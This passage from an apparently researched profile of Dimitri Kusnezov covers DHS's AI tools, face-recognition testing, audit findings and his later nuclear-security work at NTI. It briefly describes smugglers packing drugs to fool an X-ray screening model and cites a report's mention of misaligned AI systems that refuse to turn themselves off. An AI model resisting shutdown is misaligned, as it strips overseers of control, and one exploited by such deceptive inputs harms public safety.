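He could have meant either that investigators produced each lead in a fiftieth of the time or that they produced fifty times as many leads. The two numbers in the interview also do not quite match. A fiftieth of three years is about 22 days, so if "days" meant a week or less, the improvement was more than 150-fold. He may have been describing different tasks. He did not name a tool or give a baseline in the interview.

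StreamView is the most likely candidate, though no source connects it to the claim. It combines livestream data from different sources, matches the names and accounts that appear in them and identifies the most active offenders, and investigators then judge the results. Will Crogan, an HSI official, gave a more specific estimate in Nextgov/FCW's *DHS looks to AI to help solve child abuse cases* (2023), saying that identifying a customer who was paying for abuse had taken two weeks and now took half a working day. Two weeks contain ten working days, so his estimate implies a twentyfold improvement for one part of an investigation. That is well short of fiftyfold, and it is also an official's estimate, not a published measurement.

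Other tools were in use, including software Kusnezov mentioned that makes a face in a photograph look older or younger. In Operation Renewed Hope in 2023, HSI used machine learning to enhance old images and identified 311 previously unknown victims. Biometric Update's *US Homeland Security is using Clearview AI to crack pedophile cold cases*, relaying a Forbes report, describes a three-week HSI operation that searched for faces with the commercial product Clearview AI. S&T and HSI were also developing SpeechView, a companion to StreamView that analyses voices in recordings. In late 2023 they did not expect it to be available until early 2025, so it is unlikely to explain much of an improvement that Kusnezov dated to the previous year.

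In its published account of StreamView, S&T credits the prototype with helping to rescue 133 victims, arrest 124 traffickers and buyers, break up 29 criminal networks and generate more than 600 leads and referrals since 2021. That is a useful output for two offices over about four years, but it cannot confirm a fiftyfold gain, because the account gives no figure for speed and does not compare the totals with earlier years or with offices that lacked the tool.

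In another operation, in June 2024, 32 investigators from 10 countries spent a week in The Hague examining evidence from HSI's cases in the Philippines. They developed leads on 197 buyers of livestreamed abuse, according to ICE's press release *HSI, Europol Joint Operation Generates 197 New Leads on Criminal Buyers*, which mentions no AI tool. Bringing enough skilled people together can also produce a surge of leads, so a rise during the year AI was introduced does not show how much the AI contributed without a comparison.

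Kusnezov's other statistic has the same weakness. He said that AI tools built into the department's data had increased fentanyl seizures by 50 per cent in a few months, but seizures also depend on how much fentanyl traffickers send and how many vehicles officers search. The tools were probably a real help with both crimes, but his figures are best read as an enthusiastic official's impressions.

### Testing face recognition

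S&T's tests of face recognition are much better evidence, because the department published the design and the error rates. In January 2025 DHS released results for eight of the 14 uses of face recognition and face capture that it had identified. S&T tested the most significant ones at its Maryland Test Facility. In 2023 and 2024 it tested TSA's checkpoint machines with more than 1,600 volunteers, in what Nextgov/FCW's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025) describes as a very large scenario test. A scenario test imitates the place where people will use the equipment, so it also reveals failures that testing the software on stored photographs would miss.

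The checkpoint machine, called CAT-2, must take a usable picture of the traveller's face and then compare it with the photograph on the traveller's identity document. Either step can fail. The table gives some results that Nextgov/FCW and MeriTalk, another trade publication, reported.

| System | Overall result | Differences between groups |
|---|---|---|
| CAT-2 identity check (TSA) | Capture and matching both succeeded more than 99% of the time | Matching: 98% for Black volunteers, more than 99% for white volunteers |
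| Global Entry touchless portals (CBP) | Not reported separately | Matching: 97% at ages 18–30, more than 99% at other ages |
| PreCheck touchless system (TSA pilot) | Capture 93%, matching more than 99% | Capture: 88% to 97%, with less success for darker skin |

DHS concluded that CAT-2's results did not vary significantly by age, sex, race or skin tone. A 98 per cent success rate means two failures in every hundred people, twice as many as at 99 per cent. But such a gap can reflect the results of only a few people. In a group of 300 volunteers, six failures would give a success rate of 98 per cent.

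The PreCheck pilot had the clearest problem, which was in the software that checks for a face in the photograph before any matching begins. A test of the matching software alone would have scored the system above 99 per cent and missed the fault. DHS responded by adding a way for staff to take the picture manually and by planning to try new software. Kusnezov wanted more testing of the kind that found this fault, although S&T's specialists developed the test facility's methods.

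These success rates count volunteers whom the machines matched with their own photographs. They do not measure how often a machine would accept the wrong person, which is important for assessing bias. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights (2024) warned that even the best algorithms are likely to produce more false matches for some groups, especially Black people, people of East Asian descent, women and older adults, but it called S&T's programme a promising model for testing. GAO's *Biometric Identification Technologies* (2024) found that researchers had studied performance in real settings much less than in laboratories. TSA partly filled that gap by doing limited testing at airports and giving the data to S&T for independent analysis.

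Lawmakers in both parties and privacy advocates worried about the spread of government surveillance, a concern that greater accuracy does not resolve because it makes facial recognition more effective for surveillance. In November 2024 a bipartisan group of senators asked the department's inspector general to examine TSA's authority to use the technology and its handling of travellers' data. TSA and DHS answered that travellers can opt out, that airport signs tell them so, and that the machines delete photographs after a match. They also acknowledged that TSA can change the settings to keep data for testing, so the protection depends partly on TSA's policy.

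### The auditors' criticism

Federal auditors found that DHS was worse at keeping track of its AI than at writing principles for it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (February 2024) showed that the department did not check whether the entries in its public inventory of AI uses were AI, and that one of the two cybersecurity entries was not.

The inspector general published a broader audit in early February 2025, a few weeks after Kusnezov left, praising the Task Force and the new policies but making 20 recommendations. DHS had adopted an AI strategy in 2020 but never written a plan to carry it out. The privacy office had no formal process for identifying and tracking the reviews it was supposed to make, and the civil rights office had not finished its framework for assessing AI risks. Both offices were short of resources. Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal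 policy shifts* adds that the department had reported 13 uses of AI at least a year late.

The inspector general found that the Task Force chaired by Kusnezov and Hysen had not finished updating the 2020 strategy, and recommended that it do so. The plan was already missing when they took over, but they had had almost two years to fix that. DHS agreed with all the findings, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025).

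### Departure and succession

Kusnezov left office on 10 January 2025, ten days before Donald Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The Senate homeland security committee considered Trump's nominee for under secretary, Pedro Allende, on 24 July 2025, and Dallas Express' *Pedro M. Allende Confirmed As DHS Under Secretary For Science And Technology* (2026) reported his confirmation on 20 January 2026. S&T had therefore gone without a confirmed head for most or all of a year. Allende took over a directorate under pressure to protect infrastructure and strengthen border security before the 2026 World Cup and the country's 250th anniversary.

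Parts of the AI work continued after the change of government. In spring 2025 HSI was preparing to offer StreamView to its offices across the country. DHSChat, the department's internal generative AI tool, was in use. GovWin IQ's *DHS Artificial Intelligence Efforts Sustain Momentum and Funding*, from August 2025, reports that the fiscal 2026 budget kept an S&T activity for testing and evaluating AI, with $180,000 for an expert. This was a much smaller commitment than the department-wide testbed that the 2024 roadmap had promised.

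## What he has said about AI risk, and his work at the Nuclear Threat Initiative

At the Department of Homeland Security, Kusnezov often spoke about what he called the adversarial side of AI, by which he meant both people using AI to do harm and people attacking systems that depend on it. Machine-learning researchers use "adversarial" more narrowly, for inputs designed to fool a model. Most of his remarks survive only as a few sentences in the trade press, so he may have proposed remedies that reporters left out.

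### Hostile uses of AI

In April 2023, the month Mayorkas set up the AI Task Force, Kusnezov gave the opening talk at an online forum on homeland security technology. According to Defense One's *DHS Is Trying to Predict How AI Will Be Used for Harm*, he mentioned deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos or recordings) and errors by ChatGPT. He said more about water and power systems, where operators were starting to install equipment that runs itself. He said these devices would communicate automatically through code "that we'll never be aware of". Operators who do not know what their machines are exchanging may also miss an attacker's commands.

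He wanted the United States to help develop standards at home and abroad to prepare for such attacks, and S&T's contracts to allow for changes in the technology. Defense One describes the standards as a kind of regulation, but many technical standards are voluntary, and Kusnezov does not call for binding rules in the remarks the article quotes.

He was also looking for ways to use the same technology. TSA alone took five million images a day, and he wondered whether the department could benefit from foundation models, which are large AI models trained on huge amounts of data to do many different tasks. He suggested they might reveal risks at airports and borders that smaller data sets would not show, according to GovCon Wire's *DHS’ Dimitri Kusnezov Shares Vision for AI, Quantum & Other Tech Developments*. In the same talk he said that AI worked but had no theory, while quantum technology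 had a theory but no fully working machine. The missing theory matters for safety because engineers cannot calculate in advance where an AI system will fail, so they have to test it. This is a good argument for the test sites that Kusnezov later made a priority.

In an interview with Federal News Network, he explained why he saw AI as a different problem from cybersecurity. A hacker has to get instructions into a computer, he said, but with AI "you don't even have to touch a system to subvert its intent". A smuggler might, for example, learn to pack drugs so that the model screening cargo classifies the X-ray image as harmless. A firewall would not prevent this, because the smuggler never breaks into the network. The difference is a little less clear than he suggests, since some ordinary cyberattacks, such as flooding a website with requests, do not insert code either. But he is right that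 securing the network does not secure the model, and someone also has to test how the model responds to deceptive inputs.

By autumn 2023 he was talking more about AI that deceives people. At a Dell Technologies forum in Washington he called hostile AI "beyond a cyber problem", MeriTalk reported. He was worried about threats to democratic institutions and about transnational repression, in which governments intimidate or silence people living in other countries. He also said that an immigration officer might not know whether the person in an interview was real, and that an automated voice might call 911, the US emergency number, claim to be hiding from a gunman in an elementary school, and answer the dispatcher's questions in real time.

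Kusnezov said that nobody could trace such calls, because they come over the internet. Police have in fact caught people who made hoax calls this way, but a dispatcher has to respond long before an investigation can finish. MeriTalk's article contains no specific defence against fake callers or fake applicants. Kusnezov said the Task Force had spent its first months asking the DHS agencies what they were doing with AI and what they wanted from it, and he expected it to report in early summer.

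A few months later, he talked about a slower kind of damage on ITSPmagazine's podcast *AI is the 5th Industrial Revolution*, recorded after the CES technology fair in January 2024. He said that as a scientist he had always gone back to peer-reviewed journals for facts. His grandchildren, though, were growing up with software that erases people from photographs, and he thought people listened to whatever reinforced what they liked to hear. When the host asked what new social contract this required, he said he did not know.

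In a summer 2024 interview with AFCEA, Kusnezov again discussed repression, saying that foreign governments could now choose their targets far more selectively and address them in their own dialect. He thought the appetite for AI tools was "too ferocious" to stop, so the question was how to manage their risks. He also warned that adding an AI platform to the department's existing systems would not be enough.

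### Nonlinear change

He returned most often to the idea that the world is "nonlinear". In physics, a system is linear if its response to two causes together equals the sum of its responses to each one alone. Kusnezov used "nonlinear" more loosely, to describe a future that past trends do not predict.

On the ITSPmagazine podcast, he said that the usual way of handling emergencies suits a linear world. When a hurricane or a holiday rush comes, the department sends in extra people, and afterwards things go back to normal. He thought this might stop working because of climate change and the way new technologies combine. As Arctic ice melts, for instance, ships will start using northern routes, and the Coast Guard will have to watch them and carry out rescues there. He compared machine learning, big data, gene editing and nanomaterials to Lego blocks that people can build into something new,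 and he called AI the glue.

The second reason is closer to the physicist's meaning, because a combination can do things that its parts cannot do separately. His hoax emergency call is a good example, here with invented numbers. Suppose a city gets two false reports of school shootings a year, and the number has been growing by 10 per cent annually. At that rate, it would get about three a year in five years' time. But three technologies have meanwhile become cheap: internet telephony, which hides where a call comes from; synthetic speech, which supplies a frightened voice; and language models, which can answer questions. Without a language model, a recording would be exposed by the dispatcher's first question, and a language model cannot make the call without a voice. With all three technologies, one person could place 50 convincing calls in a morning. If each call occupies ten police officers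 for an hour, the city loses 500 hours of police time. Sending in more people does not solve the problem, because an extra call costs the hoaxer almost nothing.

Yet a planner could have predicted this by asking what the existing parts could do together. Hoax calls are old, and all three technologies were in public use. This case differs from the surprises Kusnezov described on the podcast, which he said the department would face but probably could not anticipate.

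His argument is stronger when there are many technologies to combine. He spoke of "dozens" of emerging technologies, and his Lego example combined four. With 24 technologies there are 10,626 groups of four, too many for anyone to study one by one. Most would be useless or harmless, so the practical problem is picking out the dangerous ones. Kusnezov did not propose a method for that in these interviews.

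He did propose flexibility. He told Federal News Network that he was "not a fan of strategic plans", since it made no sense to fix an end point in a world that nobody could predict. On the podcast he added that officials should be able to change direction without anyone treating the change as a failure. His argument is reasonable but limited, because a plan does not need to predict the future. Emergency planners decide in advance who will evacuate whom without knowing where the next hurricane will land. A plan also gives outsiders something to check. The department's lack of a plan for its AI strategy, which the inspector general criticised, shows the disadvantage of going without one, though there is no evidence that the plan was missing because Kusnezov disliked plans.

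His ideas about buying technology were more definite. Homeland Security needs unusual equipment in small numbers, such as cargo scanners and radios for Coast Guard cutters, so its orders alone cannot sustain a market. Kusnezov wanted S&T to discuss companies' five-year plans with them instead of publishing a request for proposals and waiting for offers. He also wanted it to bring in technology from other firms and perhaps join in the one-off engineering work that a new product needs. He told Federal News Network that a new technology needed a commercial future from the start, so that industry could maintain and upgrade it. Like the test sites, these are practical proposals for running a research agency, but they do not settle which AI threats should come first or what anyone outside the department should have to do about them.

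### Loss of control, regulation and nuclear command

In these speeches and interviews, Kusnezov describes risks from people who misuse AI, attacks on systems that depend on it, and AI that makes mistakes. Many AI researchers also worry about loss of control, in which an advanced system pursues aims its developers did not intend and resists correction. Kusnezov has made no known public statement on that danger, on whether governments should regulate the companies that develop advanced AI, or on what part AI should play in decisions to use nuclear weapons.

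A few of his remarks come close to these subjects. His comment about devices exchanging code that nobody sees was about people losing track of what machines do, but the danger he had in mind was an outside attacker. In an interview for AFCEA's *On Point* early in his time at DHS, he said that many emerging technologies "raise serious ethical, regulatory and treaty issues". He was speaking about new technologies in general and did not say what the rules or treaties should contain. These remarks are not enough to infer a position for or against.

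### FutureSafe

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is a non-profit organisation in Washington that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary who was NTI's chief executive at the start of 2025, had worked closely with Kusnezov at the Energy Department. NTI made Kusnezov its vice president for science and technology and put him in charge of a new programme, FutureSafe. According to NTI's *Announcing FutureSafe*, the programme would study how AI and other new technologies affect nuclear security, set out the risks and benefits of using AI in modernising nuclear weapons, and encourage new tools for detecting the spread of nuclear weapons and verifying agreements. NTI's biosecurity team, under Jaime Yassif, led the biological side.

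On 30 January 2025, 20 days after leaving DHS, Kusnezov gave the closing remarks at a meeting of NTI's science and technology advisers. He said surprises "may come from the blending of different technologies", the same idea he had put forward in government. The advisers had also discussed the uncertainties of AI in nuclear decisions, but the remarks NTI published from him do not cover that subject.

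Later that year he hosted Kimberly Budil, the director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, in NTI's series of public conversations about technology and security. His account of the event, NTI's *Inside the Lab Powering U.S. National Security*, returns to the subject of supercomputers, which he once funded. Livermore's El Capitan has a peak speed of 2.75 exaflops, or 2.75 million trillion operations a second, which is 27,500 times the 100-teraflop goal from his years as director. Budil said the laboratory could now run detailed three-dimensional simulations of complete systems every day. Kusnezov thought this would help prevent a return to nuclear test explosions. He also wrote that modernising the country's ageing nuclear infrastructure could cost trillions of dollars and called for new approaches, but did not describe any.

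He gave fusion as an example of knowledge moving out of government. Livermore's National Ignition Facility had produced more energy from fusion than its lasers delivered to start the reaction. Its progress encouraged private fusion companies, and nuclear expertise was moving to them. He concluded that anyone who wanted to keep the world safe needed to work with a wider range of partners.

FutureSafe's first product, a report based on interviews with 32 experts, came out in November 2025. In *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) thank Kusnezov for his support and guidance. He is not one of the five authors, so the report is not evidence of his opinions, though its theme is close to his.

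One of its warnings is that an enemy could use data from phones and other devices, sold by data brokers, to identify the people who look after nuclear weapons and work out their routines. AI could then write a different deceptive or threatening message to each of them, sent by private email or text so that their employer would not see it. Shaw and colleagues do not estimate how likely this is. They also cite an attack in June 2025, when Ukraine launched drones from civilian trucks parked near five Russian airbases and reportedly hit bombers capable of carrying nuclear weapons.

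NTI's advisers had worried that requiring a person to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, known as keeping a "human in the loop", might be necessary but not sufficient, because false information can still mislead that person. Shaw and colleagues also mention misaligned AI, including systems that refuse to turn themselves off, but they focus on how people could use new technologies against nuclear forces and leave aside how AI might come to control the weapons.

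They ask Congress to set up a national commission on innovation in nuclear security and to find new ways for the government to work with technology companies. The request is more definite than most of Kusnezov's own, although the commission would still have to work out the policy.

Kusnezov discussed the programme on the NatSec Tech podcast episode *Dimitri Kusnezov on the Opportunities at the Intersection of AI*, released on 4 December 2025. According to the producers' summary, he said that AI and gene editing had made it easier to create sophisticated threats, and that fighting technology with technology was "the only path forward". If those were his words, he had narrowed his position since 2023, when he also wanted standards, but the producers may have simplified what he said.

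On its *AI & Tech* page in August 2026, NTI described two projects in this spirit: using AI agents to measure nuclear and biological risk in real time, and building an early warning system called FutureSafe to spot dangerous developments in technology. Such a system could help in choosing which combinations to worry about, but NTI reported no results from it on the page.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative listed Kusnezov as former staff by mid-June 2026, so he probably left in the preceding six months or so. His profile there gives no date or reason for his departure, and there is no public record of what he does now.
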